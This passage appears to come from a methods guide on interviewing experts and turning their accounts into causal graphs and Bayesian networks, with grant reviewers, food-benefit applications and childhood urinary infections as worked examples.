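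This method, used in interviews with paramedics, produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims before they show the standard symptoms, and the list became the basis for a training video. But Klein and MacGregor's main evidence that their accounts are accurate is that the experts were pleased with them. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study would presumably also have been pleased with a report that repeated their mistaken reasons.

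Memorable incidents can also distort the picture of routine judgement. If Reviewer 1 chooses to talk about an applicant who had invented a qualification, honesty will look like a major influence on her scores, although it is rarely in doubt. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a shorter version of the interview that starts from the expert's most recent case, whatever it was. Hoffman recommends it mainly for learning about a field and getting to know the expert. It would also balance the unusual cases in a model of everyday scoring.

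### Applied cognitive task analysis

Militello and Hutton published applied cognitive task analysis in 1998 as a simpler set of techniques for people without a research background. It has four parts:

- **Task diagram.** The expert divides a task into three to six steps and says which of them takes the most thought. This takes up to half an hour.
- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer spends up to two hours on the hardest step, asking for examples of things that experts do better than novices. One question asks for a time when something "popped out" that others had missed. Another asks for a time when the equipment pointed one way and the expert's judgement another.
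- **Simulation interview.** The expert works through a difficult scenario. At each major event, she says what she would do, what she thinks is going on, which cues make her think so, and what mistakes a novice might make.
- **Table of cognitive demands.** The interviewer summarises the results in a table. Each row names a difficult part of the task and lists why it is difficult, the common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use.

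*Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes teaching engineers to interview each other with the task diagram, the knowledge audit and the table. The 25 engineers worked for a global fuel and lubricant additives company. Three took part in a pilot, and the other 22 had three days of training spread over three months.

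The engineers found the interviews tiring and, at first, emotionally difficult. One group produced much thinner results than the others. The interviewee felt sure they had given solid information, but their answers were monosyllabic and at times condescending. A difference in seniority seems to have contributed. A junior member of a funder's staff could easily have the same trouble interviewing an eminent reviewer. Gore and colleagues also advise against pairing close colleagues, who tend to skip questions because the answers seem obvious.

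Other pairs did much better. Several engineers described noticing odd smells in the morning and adjusting the manufacturing process before it ruined a new additive. The importance of smell and other sensations surprised the engineers. An experienced researcher also analysed one task independently and produced a table comparable to theirs.

Most participants thought the method was effective. However, the study had no comparison group using ordinary interviews, and Gore and colleagues did not measure whether novices learned better from the results. The study shows that engineers can learn to run useful interviews in a few days, but it does not show how much they still miss.

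### Questions that connect the variables

Neither method was designed to produce a causal graph. A table of cognitive demands might list an odd smell as a cue, but it has no column for what the smell affects. The smell might prompt an engineer to adjust the process out of habit, or it might make her suspect a particular fault, which she would then check for. These two possibilities have different causal graphs, and a timeline does not help distinguish them because it gives only the order of events.

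The critical decision method asks about causes, but fire officers often answer by explaining the fire rather than their own judgement. For example, an officer might say that a building's materials affect how quickly a fire spreads, which belongs in a model of how fires behave. In a model of the officer's judgement, the arrow runs from what he can see of the building to his estimate of how quickly the fire will spread.

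Four further questions supply the missing connections:

1. What directly affects this variable?
2. What does this variable directly affect?
3. Does a newly named variable replace an existing direct link?
4. Would the verdict change if only this cue changed?

The interviewer should start with the reviewer's verdict and work backwards, asking what moved the score, then what moved each thing the reviewer names, until she names something on the page. This is quicker than asking about every pair of variables, since fifteen variables form 105 pairs. For each cause, the interviewer also asks whether more of it raises or lowers the effect. Mascaro and colleagues limited their model of COVID-19 in the lungs in a similar way. They began with the two ends of the process, the virus entering the upper throat and the failure of several organs, and left out variables that did not lie on a path between them.

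Asking experts what each cue affects, as well as what affects each judgement, helps to find common causes, such as clear writing that makes a proposal look both more feasible and more novel. Questions about feasibility alone would reveal only the effect on feasibility.

The replacement question is needed because experts often name the first and last links of a chain before the middle. If a reviewer says that a strong team raised her score, the interviewer draws T→S, from track record to score. If she later mentions judged feasibility (F), the interviewer asks her to imagine that feasibility was settled and only the team was different. There are two main possibilities:

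- The team no longer matters. The path T→F→S replaces T→S.
- The team still matters. The graph needs both the path and the direct arrow.

A new variable can also affect both ends of an existing arrow, as when a bad first impression lowers both judged feasibility (F) and the score (S). If feasibility makes no difference to the score once the impression is held fixed, arrows from the impression to F and to S replace F→S.

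An interviewer could keep adding intermediate steps indefinitely. Mascaro and colleagues point out that models with more or fewer steps can all be correct, and that the choice depends on the model's purpose. For example, a medical model needs a variable for every stage at which a treatment might intervene. A funder that counts track record only as evidence of feasibility needs a separate variable for feasibility. If the funder only wants to know whether reputation matters, T→S is enough.

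The last question checks a whole path at once. It changes one thing on the page and lets the reviewer's opinions change as a result, whereas the replacement question holds one of those opinions fixed. This is useful because every arrow in a chain can be correct without the first variable affecting the last. In Reviewer 3's graph, track record affects feasibility, which affects novelty (N), which affects the score. But if a better record only makes a feasible plan look slightly more feasible, and novelty drops only when the plan looks impossible, the record would make no difference to the score.

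### An exchange with Reviewer 1

Suppose Reviewer 1 gives a proposal a high score. The interviewer asks why, and she says, "It's a strong team." The interviewer pencils in T→S and asks how the team's strength affected her reading of the proposal. "I believed the schedule," she says. "They've built one of these before." The interviewer adds T→F and F→S but doesn't yet know whether to keep T→S.

The interviewer asks her to imagine that an engineer she trusts had checked the plan and found it sound, then asks what score she would have given the same proposal if it had come from a team she had never heard of. "The same," she says. "If it works, it works." Since the team doesn't change her score once she knows the plan is sound, the interviewer deletes the arrow T→S.

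The interviewer then asks what else moved the score, and she says that the idea was new. When asked how the idea would have struck her if she had doubted the schedule, she says, "Just as new, only riskier." The graph therefore has an arrow from novelty to the score (N→S) but none from feasibility to novelty (F→N). Finally, the interviewer asks what she would have done if only the CVs had been different and no engineer had checked anything. She says, "I'd have worried about the schedule, so maybe a point lower." This answer fits a path from track record through feasibility to the score.

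The evidence for T→F is stronger than the evidence for leaving out T→S. Reviewer 1 volunteered T→F while discussing a real proposal, but the absence of T→S depends on her prediction of what she would do in an imaginary case. The stocking shoppers were just as confident that position made no difference. The variable dictionary should record this difference in evidence, and a funder that needs to be sure about T→S should give her proposals with the CVs swapped.

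### Where interviewers go wrong

Leading questions are especially hard to avoid with imaginary cases, because the interviewer has to name a variable. The interviewer can reduce this risk by leaving the effect open ("What, if anything, would have changed?") and asking about variables the expert has already mentioned. As a check, the interviewer can also ask about something very unlikely to matter, such as the order of the applicants' names. If Reviewer 1 readily explains how that influenced her too, her other explanations deserve less trust.

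Another mistake is to ask for principles instead of cases. Asked "What makes a good proposal?", Reviewer 1 may recite the funder's guidance. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see on the buildings there. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that a formal procedure would hardly allow such a rule, and a forecaster is unlikely to mention it when asked about the principles of forecasting fog. But a single case can reveal only the influences that affected it, so the interviewer needs several, including proposals that the reviewer scored low.

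Interviewers can also impose their own structure on an expert's account. Klein and MacGregor objected to knowledge engineers who made experts describe their work in the format a computer program required, because the resulting accounts were unnatural and often meaningless. A causal graph is such a format. The interviewer can reduce the problem by hearing the expert's whole story before drawing any of the graph.

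Mascaro and colleagues usually do the opposite. Their modellers prepare a rough draft with help from one expert, then strip it down to the essentials before showing it to others. This saves the experts' time, and when the subject is a disease, the draft can draw on published research. No such research exists on how Reviewer 1 scores proposals, so a draft of her graph would be the interviewer's guess, and she might accept it because it sounds reasonable.

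### Saving questions when the verdict is yes or no

If the expert's judgement is a yes or no, the interviewer can ask her about imaginary cases and work out her rule from the answers. However, the number of possible cases doubles with every yes/no factor. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) reduces the number the interviewer has to ask about by assuming that raising a factor never turns a yes into a no. If the expert says yes to a case, she would then also say yes to any case that is at least as high on every factor, and if she says no, she would also say no to any case that is no higher on any factor.

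In their worked example, a research team has to decide whether to write a funding application. There are seven factors:

- alignment with the call, including innovation
- the organisation's preparedness
- feasibility
- finances
- support from collaborators
- ability to meet the compliance requirements
- impact, including manageable risks

Each is either satisfactory or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 cases. Four answers settle 83 of them.

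| Case | Answer | What follows | Newly settled | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only collaborators, compliance and impact are unsatisfactory | No | No whenever those three are all unsatisfactory | 16 | 16 |
| Only preparedness and finances are unsatisfactory | Yes | Yes whenever the other five are satisfactory | 4 | 20 |
| Only alignment is unsatisfactory | No | No whenever alignment is unsatisfactory | 56 | 76 |
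| Only feasibility, collaborators and impact are unsatisfactory | Yes | Yes whenever the other four are satisfactory | 7 | 83 |

The third answer settles the most cases. It covers the 64 in which alignment is unsatisfactory, eight of which the first answer had already settled. If the expert had said yes, the answer would have settled only one new case.

The saving therefore depends on the expert's rule. If she cares only about alignment, two questions settle all 128 cases, because she says yes when only alignment is satisfactory and no when every factor except alignment is. If her rule is that any four factors are enough, the interviewer needs 70 questions. He must ask about all 35 cases with exactly four satisfactory factors and all 35 with exactly three, because answers about other cases can't settle them.

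The answers also reveal causal arrows. One case in which changing a factor alone changes the verdict is enough for an arrow, and the four answers already imply such a case for two factors:

- **Alignment.** The expert says no when only alignment is unsatisfactory. Her second answer implies yes when everything is satisfactory.
- **Compliance.** Her first answer was no to a case in which collaborators, compliance and impact were unsatisfactory. Her fourth answer implies yes to the same case with compliance put right.

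The other five factors might still be irrelevant. The procedure also cannot find arrows between factors, such as an influence of preparedness on feasibility, because each imaginary case fixes the value of every factor. The interviewer still has to ask about those arrows.

The assumption fails if more of a factor sometimes hurts. Reviewer 2 thinks that novel ideas are harder to carry out, so she scores them lower. This is easy to fix by making "familiar" the satisfactory answer instead of "novel". The fix does not work for a reviewer who rewards novelty from a strong team but punishes it from a weak one, because neither answer is always better. Kovalerchuk and Fegley restrict the method to decisions for which the assumption is plausible, and ask for a justification where there may be such trade-offs.

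A careless answer can also make many verdicts wrong. If the expert's third answer was a slip, up to 56 could be affected. The interviewer should therefore ask about a few cases that earlier answers have supposedly settled. If the expert contradicts an inferred verdict, either she is inconsistent or the assumption is false. Asking her the original question again helps to tell which.

### Interviews by language models

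Language models can help to prepare the questions. Kovalerchuk and Fegley used Perplexity, a search service that draws on several models, to write 20 yes/no questions for a team deciding whether to apply for funding. The questions were reasonable but generic. When the researchers asked how to combine the answers, the models proposed fixed rules without justifying them. For three questions about impact, the plan for sharing results and risk, they suggested three possible rules:

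- Yes if at least two of the three answers are yes.
- Yes if the weights of the yes answers add up to at least half, with impact counting for 50 per cent and the others for 25 each.
- No if impact is a no. Otherwise, yes if at least one of the others is a yes.

The models illustrated the rules with a project that fell short only on its plan for sharing results, and all three rules give the answer yes for that project. A better interviewer would choose cases where the rules give different answers. If only impact is unsatisfactory, the third rule gives no and the other two give yes. If only impact is satisfactory, the second rule gives yes and the other two give no. Asking the expert about these two cases would rule out at least two of the three rules, and might rule out all of them.

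Other systems conduct the interview themselves and build a graph as they go. In Li, Mo and colleagues' *HugAgent* (2025), a chatbot interviews people about healthcare, surveillance or zoning. It keeps a causal network of the person's beliefs and uses it to decide which variables and arrows to ask about next. Each interview yields 8 to 20 questions and answers. The researchers kept data from 54 of more than 120 participants. The participants were members of the public giving their opinions, not experts judging cases.

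Li and colleagues measured how well language models could predict a participant's answers from the rest of the interview. One kind of question asked whether a factor, such as more reliable technology, raised or lowered the person's support for surveillance cameras. When 13 participants answered such questions again after two weeks, they matched their own earlier answers about 85 per cent of the time. The best models were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate than that. These figures do not show whether the chatbot's networks had the right arrows, since a model can predict someone's opinions without representing how they depend on each other. The retest is also a useful warning to human interviewers, because it suggests that people may change their minds about even the direction of an influence.

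Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026), in *Graphing the Everyday*, did ask people to check their graphs. A voice assistant interviewed 16 participants about their daily routines and turned what they said into a graph of events, places and free time. The participants then inspected the graph while thinking aloud. The researchers divided their feedback into 221 comments, including these:

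| Problem | Comments |
|---|---|
| Something the participant had said was missing | 20 |
| Events were in the wrong order | 20 |
| Times were wrong | 16 |
| One thing appeared several times under different names | 12 |
| The assistant repeated itself when the participant pushed back | 12 |

These comment counts do not give an error rate. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better. Participants praised how natural the conversation felt in 29 comments, so an interview can evidently be pleasant and still produce an inaccurate graph.

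The graphs showed routines, not causes, but some of the same errors would be worse in a causal graph. For example, the assistant stored "office" and "workplace" as two places. If an interviewing program stored "track record" and "strong team" as two variables, it might ask Reviewer 1 whether the team would still matter with the track record held fixed. She could not answer sensibly, because she had used both phrases for the same thing. Participants noticed errors in the graph they had missed while talking, so a program should show the reviewer its list of variables before asking how they are connected.

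## Turning what experts say into a graph

After the interview, someone has to decide which sentences in the transcript are claims about causes, and which variables they refer to. Researchers who study how managers and officials think do this by drawing causal maps, which are diagrams of the cause-and-effect relations a person has expressed. Each arrow usually has a plus or minus sign to show whether more of the cause brings more or less of the effect. A causal map looks like a causal graph, but it records only what the person said. It can contain loops, and a missing arrow may mean only that the subject never came up.

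In *A Bayesian network approach to making inferences in causal maps*, Nadkarni and Shenoy (2001) showed how to correct a causal map so that it can serve as a Bayesian network. Their 2004 paper, *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks*, added step-by-step instructions for drawing the map from a transcript. In *Managing Venture Capital Investment Decisions*, Mishra, Kemmerer and Shenoy applied the method to a judgement much like the reviewers', interviewing venture capitalists about how they choose investments. The order of work has not changed much since. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) describes the usual practice as discussing the structure with experts in plain language before filling in any probabilities.

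### From transcript to map

Suppose Reviewer 2 is explaining a low score. The coder, who analyses the transcript, first marks every sentence that contains a causal connector, such as "because", "so", "leads to" or "if". The coder then splits each marked sentence into a cause and an effect in the reviewer's own words, and finally replaces those words with variable names, here N for judged novelty, F for judged feasibility and S for the score.

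| What Reviewer 2 says | Cause | Effect | Coded arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has tried this method, so I wasn't sure they could pull it off." | nobody has tried this method | wasn't sure they could pull it off | N→F, minus |
| "If I can't see it working, I mark it down." | can't see it working | mark it down | F→S, plus |

The second arrow has a plus sign because lower feasibility goes with a lower score. The two arrows join into a chain, N→F→S, because they share a variable. But Reviewer 2 never used the word "feasibility". The coder decided that "pull it off" and "see it working" meant the same thing. If the first phrase was about the team's competence and the second about the method, there are two variables and the arrows don't form a chain.

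Nadkarni and Shenoy recommend that several coders agree on the names, by consensus or majority, and that the expert then confirms them. They also considered having a program find the connectors and split the sentences. This is quicker, but a program with a fixed list of connectors misses unusual wording. A current language model would recognise most of it, but someone would still have to check which phrases mean the same thing.

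Which problems to group together depends on what the model is for. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, discuss interviews about why eligible Americans fail to get food benefits. One benefits office would not waive its face-to-face interview for an applicant who had no transport. Another applicant could not attend because she was at work. Wilkerson and Smith treat both cases as one problem, the failure to waive the interview. That makes sense for someone who might change the interview rule, but a planner deciding whether to run a bus to the office would need to treat them separately.

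Each variable also needs a set of possible values that covers every case without overlapping. More values give more detail but require many more probabilities. If Reviewer 2's score depends directly on two variables and all three are either high or low, its probability table needs four numbers. If all three have five levels, the table needs 100 numbers, four for each of the 25 combinations of the two causes.

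Mascaro and colleagues recommend true-or-false variables where possible, with names that state what "true" means. Experts who read their COVID-19 graphs tended to assume that every arrow meant "more of this leads to more of that", even where the opposite was true. The modellers therefore preferred names such as "poor perfusion" to "perfusion" (the flow of blood through tissue). In Reviewer 2's graph, replacing "novelty" with "the idea looks familiar" would give every arrow a plus sign.

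### Four faults to correct

Nadkarni and Shenoy identify four faults that the coder has to correct, with the expert's help, before the finished map can be a causal graph. A reviewer could easily say something that introduces any one of them.

When an expert says, "I look at the team, and I look at whether it'll work," the coder draws no arrow from track record (T) because the sentence has no causal connector. In a causal map, the missing arrow is only a gap, but in a Bayesian network it means that track record makes no difference to the score.

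Nadkarni and Shenoy find such gaps with an adjacency matrix, a grid that lists the variables as causes down the side and as effects along the top. The expert fills each cell with a plus, a minus or a zero. In one part of a marketing expert's map about launching a new product, the original interview had produced one arrow, and the matrix added five more. When Reviewer 2 reaches the cell for T and S, they might say that a good group gets the benefit of the doubt, which adds the arrow T→S.

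Every cell in the matrix is a leading question, so some of the marketing expert's five extra arrows may be links that only sounded plausible. Wilkerson and Smith prefer to ask whether the expert would learn anything new about one variable from knowing another. In their example of hunger in American neighbourhoods, they suggest asking whether the expert could infer anything about how much a neighbourhood receives in government benefits from its disposable income. The question might remind the expert that income determines who is eligible. But a yes does not always justify an arrow between the two variables, since they may have a common cause.

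A coder can mistake an indirect link for a direct one. When Reviewer 2 says, "I marked it down because it was so new," the coder draws an arrow from novelty to score (N→S). If the reviewer then says that the newness wouldn't have bothered her had she been sure the plan would work, the coder must remove N→S and leave only the path through feasibility. Otherwise the graph would wrongly show the reviewer penalising novelty for its own sake.

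When a variable has both an indirect effect and a weak direct one, Mascaro and colleagues usually delete the direct arrow to keep the graph simple, but they warn that these omissions can add up over a long chain. An indirect effect shrinks at every step. For example, the 24-point effect of track record on Reviewer 1's score for a novel proposal was the product of a 40-point effect on feasibility and a 60-point effect of feasibility on the score. With a few more steps, little of the indirect effect would remain, and the deleted arrow might have accounted for most of the real influence.

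**Reasoning from effect to cause.** A reviewer says, "I only gave it a four, so I can't have believed the schedule." She is inferring her view of the schedule (F) from the score it led her to give (S), so the arrow should be F→S. A coder who treats whatever comes before "so" as the cause will draw S→F instead. The sentence is also weak evidence for F→S, because she seems to be reconstructing her reasons rather than remembering them.

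Nadkarni and Shenoy give the example of a buyer who sees a dent in a used car and concludes that the car has been in an accident. They correct the map by drawing the arrow from the accident to the dent, which is right for a model of cars. In a model of the buyer's judgement, the coder should instead keep the arrow from the dent to the accident and rename "accident" as "buyer suspects an accident".

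**Loops.** "The more I doubted the plan, the less I liked the proposal, and the less I liked it, the more holes I found." If the coder treats how much she likes the proposal as her score, this gives F→S and S→F. Some loops are coding mistakes, such as a backwards arrow. Others are real, and usually involve the same variable at different times. Here, her first opinion of the plan affects a provisional score, which affects her later opinion, which affects the final score. Replacing F and S with these four dated variables removes the loop.

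Nadkarni and Shenoy also allow the modeller to merge the variables in a loop or drop one of the arrows. Merging feasibility with the score would prevent the funder from examining how one affects the other. Dropping S→F is reasonable if Reviewer 2 rereads only borderline proposals and the funder wants a model of an ordinary first reading. Mascaro and colleagues suggest keeping the direction that matters more for the outcome and noting the other. But a funder that suspects reviewers of choosing a score by the end of the first page needs the version with dates.

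With these corrections, Reviewer 2's graph has three arrows: N→F, F→S and T→S.

### The variable dictionary

The modeller records the definitions and the evidence behind the arrows in the variable dictionary. Here are some entries for Reviewer 2's graph.

| Entry | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F, judged feasibility (high or low) | How likely Reviewer 2 thinks the plan is to work when she decides on the score | Coded from "pull it off" and "see it working"; she confirmed that they meant the same |
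| N→F, minus | New ideas look harder to carry out | Volunteered while discussing a real proposal |
| T→S, plus | A strong team gets the benefit of the doubt | Given in answer to the grid |
| No arrow N→S | Novelty has no effect once feasibility and track record are fixed | Her prediction about an imaginary case |

In a model of a disease, the evidence would also include published research. Mascaro and colleagues attach references to variables and arrows, including references that count against an arrow. They warn that looking for references after drawing the graph makes confirmation bias more likely, and that journals seldom publish studies that found no effect. A dictionary lets outsiders check the sources and look for contrary ones, though it does not remove these biases.

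Writing definitions also tests the graph. If the modeller cannot define a variable without describing two different causes, the variable should probably be split in two. In one COVID-19 model, Mascaro and colleagues separated infection of the lining of the lungs' air sacs from infection of the nearby blood vessels because the two had different effects. In a model of later complications, they merged the two with the other respiratory infections. They also look closely at any variable with many arrows pointing to it, since this often means that nobody has worked out the steps in between.

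They advise against copying definitions from a dataset. A "feasibility" column in a funder's database, for example, would contain the number a reviewer typed into a form. This number is an effect of her opinion, and she may have adjusted it to match the overall score she had already chosen.

The dictionary can wait until the graph is fairly stable. Defining familiar terms precisely at the start can stall the work, and Mascaro and colleagues found that compiling their dictionaries took considerable effort, especially finding the literature.

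### Rough probabilities

Even a well-documented graph may not behave as the expert intended. Mascaro, Woodberry and colleagues (2024), in *The practice of qualitative parameterisation in the development of Bayesian networks*, describe a way to check this early. The modeller fills the probability tables with rough numbers, chosen so that the right variables rise and fall and the effects that should be large are larger than those that should be small. The modeller doesn't claim that the individual numbers are accurate. Modellers had long done this without a name for it, and Mascaro, Woodberry and colleagues call it qualitative parameterisation.

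The paper's example is a six-variable model of COVID-19 that runs from the virus entering the upper throat to death. The modellers gave the virus about a 1 per cent chance of entering, and gave multi-organ failure an 80 per cent chance of leading to death. The probability that the virus had entered rises to about 22 per cent when a user records that the patient died, and stays at about 1 per cent when the patient survived. The modellers have no reason to trust the 22 per cent figure, but they wanted to see a large rise after a death and almost no change after survival.

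Filling in the tables can expose mistakes in the arrows. For example, the modeller may find that, once the immune response is known, the probability of low blood oxygen is the same whether or not the virus has entered. The arrow from virus entry to low blood oxygen may then be unnecessary. The modeller may also realise that death also depends directly on the immune response, which calls for a new arrow.

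The rough numbers can also represent something that arrows cannot. Suppose Reviewer 2 says that an unworkable plan fails no matter who wrote it. The modeller might write:

| Judged feasibility | Track record | Rough probability of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| high | strong | 0.9 |
| high | weak | 0.5 |
| low | strong | 0.1 |
| low | weak | 0.1 |

The graph already included F→S and T→S, but those arrows did not show that a strong record helps only when Reviewer 2 believes in the plan. Suppose also that a familiar idea looks feasible to her with probability 0.8 and a new one with probability 0.4. Novelty then cuts a strong team's chance of a high score from 0.74 to 0.42 and a weak team's from 0.42 to 0.26, so the strong team loses twice as many percentage points. The interviewer can check this result with her, and would not have known to ask about it from the arrows alone. If she says she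 is more forgiving when a strong team tries something new, either the numbers are wrong or the graph lacks an arrow from track record to feasibility.

Mascaro and colleagues believe the practice is extremely common, based on building more than 100 networks and talking to other modellers. They do not compare projects that used it with projects that didn't, so their case for its benefits rests on examples. Someone may also later mistake the rough numbers for estimates. Mascaro and colleagues warn modellers who use these numbers as a starting point for learning from data that only the general pattern should carry over.

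### When the expert is telling a story

If Reviewer 2 is sure that an unworkable plan will fail, she may stop reading when she finds a fatal flaw and never judge whether the idea is novel. But a Bayesian network gives every variable a value in every case, so the modeller would have to supply the probability that she finds an idea novel when she hasn't read about it.

Wilkerson and Smith's answer is to let the expert's plain-language account determine the type of graph. Their example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes to buy food. They describe an application with four variables:

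- whether the household is elderly, immigrant or neither
- whether it makes an urgent application, a regular one or none
- whether the office accepts the application, rejects it or asks for a revision
- whether the payment card then works

A Bayesian network of these variables requires the probability that the office accepts an application from someone who never applied, and the probability that a rejected applicant's card works. Wilkerson and Smith point out that questions about these probabilities are absurd and would distract the experts.

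They use an event tree instead. Each point in the tree is a situation a person can be in, and each branch from it is something that can happen next, with its own probability. The branch for people who don't apply ends there. When two situations have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, the modeller can merge them, and the result is called a chain event graph.

The same form suits a reviewer who first looks for a fatal flaw, then reads the CVs, then considers novelty and finally gives a high or low score. Four two-valued variables have 16 combinations, but the tree has only nine paths: one for proposals with a fatal flaw, which always score low, and eight for the rest. The situations "strong team" and "weak team" merge immediately after she reads the CVs if the track record makes no difference to anything that follows, and stay separate if it does.

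The order of the branches shows only the reviewer's workflow, so finding out what affects her score means comparing the probabilities on different branches. The tree can also show an influence that exists only in some circumstances. In the SNAP example, elderly people may not apply because the payment seems too small for the effort, while citizens with undocumented relatives may fear the consequences for their families. Once the office has accepted a regular application, all of these groups reach the same point in the graph, so an applicant's group has no further effect on whether the card works.

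Wilkerson and Smith match several other kinds of account to kinds of graph, with these examples from food policy:

| What the expert describes | Suitable form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things that depend on one another | Bayesian network | School breakfasts, absences and test scores |
| A series of events that can end early | Chain event graph | Applying for SNAP |
| Quantities that affect one another as they change over time | Multi-regression dynamic model, a set of linked time series | Publicity, transport and attendance at summer meals |
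| A fixed amount of something moving through a system | Flow graph | Meals going from suppliers to schools |
| Some links with a clear direction and some without | Graph with both arrows and plain lines | Income and long-term health |

The flow graph is needed because the total number of meals is fixed. Anyone who knows how many meals all but one supplier provide can work out the last supplier's number, so a Bayesian network without arrows between the suppliers would be wrong.

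However, the expert's account is not always a good guide to which type of graph to use. An interviewer who uses the critical decision method asks for a story, so even a reviewer who reads everything and weighs it all at the end will tell one. Asking whether she ever stops early is safer. If she does so at only one point, adding the value "not reached" to the later variables may be simpler than changing the type of graph. Bayesian networks were also more practical when Wilkerson and Smith wrote, because good software for the alternatives was still in development. They had simplified their examples for illustration, and did not test whether the alternatives made experts' answers more accurate.

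### From the clinicians' graph to a working network

Doctors often learn procedures as flow charts, which can make it hard for them to draw a causal graph. Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022), in *Urinary tract infections in children*, saw this with clinicians and laboratory specialists in Western Australia, who were used to rules of the form "if this result, then this treatment". These experts had to adjust to a graph in which the infection is a variable that nobody can observe directly, but which affects the symptoms and test results.

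These infections are hard to diagnose in young children, who often cannot say where it hurts. Urine samples easily pick up bacteria from the skin, and earlier antibiotics can hide a real infection. A small team drafted a graph, and a wider group of experts revised it in workshops, individual meetings and written comments. Ramsay and colleagues call the result the Expert DAG (for "directed acyclic graph", a graph with arrows and no loops). Its 29 variables covered how infection develops, how samples become contaminated, and how doctors diagnose and treat the child. The graph had separate variables for whether the child had an infection and whether the doctor suspected one.

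The team then converted the Expert DAG into a working network to help doctors decide whether a child has an infection and which bacteria are responsible. They considered how relevant each variable was to that purpose, whether they had data on it, and whether a change would make the probabilities easier to set. One part of the graph shows how this worked:

1. The Expert DAG had separate variables for bacteria on the skin around the urinary opening, bacteria in the urinary tract, and bacteria arriving through the bloodstream.
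2. The team dropped the bloodstream route, which is uncommon.
3. This left a single route from the skin to the urinary tract, so they merged the two remaining variables into one called local colonisation.
4. They split local colonisation into three variables, one for each group of bacteria they wanted to tell apart: *E. coli*, other Gram-negative bacteria and Gram-positive bacteria. ("Gram" refers to a laboratory stain.) Each could be high or low.
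5. They gave the cause of the infection four possible values: one of the three groups, or no infection.

The last step assumes that two groups never cause an infection together. The working network also left out illnesses other than urinary infection that might explain the symptoms, and how doctors decide which children need urine and blood tests. Ramsay and colleagues thought richer data could allow a later version to include both. The network covered less than the Expert DAG but had more variables (36 instead of 29) because of splits like the one in step 4.

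The data came from 431 visits to the emergency department at Perth Children's Hospital. The team could usually estimate probabilities directly from the data for variables that the hospital had recorded. They surveyed experts about the unobservable variables and, in most cases, then adjusted the answers using the data.

The experts disagreed widely about how likely each group of bacteria is to cause an infection once present, compared with *E. coli*. Eight of them gave estimates, and those for Gram-positive bacteria ranged from 0.2 to 2.75 times as likely. Ramsay and colleagues concluded that the network was not yet ready for doctors to use to identify which bacteria were responsible.

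The network was fairly good at predicting whether the laboratory would grow *E. coli* from a child's sample. The team repeatedly fitted it to nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. Its average score was 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one child whose sample grew *E. coli* and one whose sample did not, it would give the first child the higher probability about 86 per cent of the time. Its predictions improved as it received more information, from age and medical history to symptoms and test results. But all the children came from one hospital and had already been prescribed antibiotics, so the network might do worse elsewhere or with milder cases.

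A predicted laboratory result is easier to check than a diagnosis of infection, because no test for the infection is certain. The network estimated that 68 per cent of the visits involved a real infection. The experts' average estimate in the survey was the same, but the team had used that survey to set the network's probabilities, so the match is very weak evidence that the estimate is right. When the team varied the relevant probabilities by 20 per cent in either direction, the estimate ranged from 44 to 87 per cent.

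The same uncertainty affects the advice the network would give a doctor. In one invented case, an irritable baby boy with a fever has already had antibiotics. If his sample grows *E. coli* but a dipstick test finds no nitrites, which are a sign of bacteria, the network gives a 46 per cent probability of an *E. coli* infection. If the dipstick does find nitrites and a blood test shows strong inflammation, the probability is 77 per cent even when the sample grows no *E. coli*. The direction of these changes follows from the clinicians' account of contamination and earlier antibiotics, but the exact percentages depend partly on numbers the experts had to guess.

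The working network could run without the Expert DAG once it was complete, but Ramsay and colleagues published both, along with their dictionaries and a full list of the differences. They recommend updating the Expert DAG first if doctors' understanding changes, then revising the working network to match.

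## Combining the graphs of several experts

Consolidation means combining the accounts or graphs of several experts into one. A funder that has interviewed its three reviewers separately might want a single graph to train new reviewers or to build a program that scores proposals. The simplest methods treat each expert's graph as a set of votes on which arrows to include.

### Four ways to combine three graphs

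The reviewers drew six different arrows between them.

| Arrow | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T→F | yes | | yes | 2 |
| F→S | yes | yes | | 2 |
| N→S | yes | | yes | 2 |
| T→S | | yes | | 1 |
| N→F | | yes | | 1 |
| F→N | | | yes | 1 |

If the funder keeps every arrow, the result includes both N→F and F→N. Novelty then affects feasibility, which affects novelty, so the result has a loop and is not a causal graph.

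If the funder keeps only the arrows that all three reviewers drew, no arrows remain. The empty graph has no loops, but it would mean that nothing affects the score. All three reviewers think that track record, feasibility and novelty can each affect the score, and they disagree only about the causal path.

A majority vote keeps T→F, F→S and N→S, which is exactly Reviewer 1's graph. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that the majority graph must be the middle expert's graph if the experts can stand in a line so that, for every arrow, those who drew it are all on one side of those who didn't. The reviewers can stand in the order 2, 1, 3. Reviewers 1 and 3 drew T→F and N→S, Reviewers 1 and 2 drew F→S, and each of the other arrows was drawn only by Reviewer 2 or only by Reviewer 3. The majority graph matches Reviewer 1's because she is in the middle, which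 is no evidence that she describes her own judgement better than the others describe theirs.

The majority graph would also mislead an auditor. It has no arrow T→S, so reputation seems to count only as evidence of feasibility, although Reviewer 2 rewards it directly.

The funder could instead keep each reviewer's variables separate. F stands for a reviewer's opinion of a plan, so Reviewer 1's F is a different variable from Reviewer 2's. If each reviewer has her own F, N and S, and they share only the track record on the page, the nine arrows fit into one graph of ten variables. The loop disappears, because novelty affects feasibility in one reviewer's mind and feasibility affects novelty in another's. Adding a variable for the shortlist, with an arrow from each score, gives a model of how the whole panel decides. But the graph grows with every reviewer, and a trainee cannot learn a single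 way of scoring from it.

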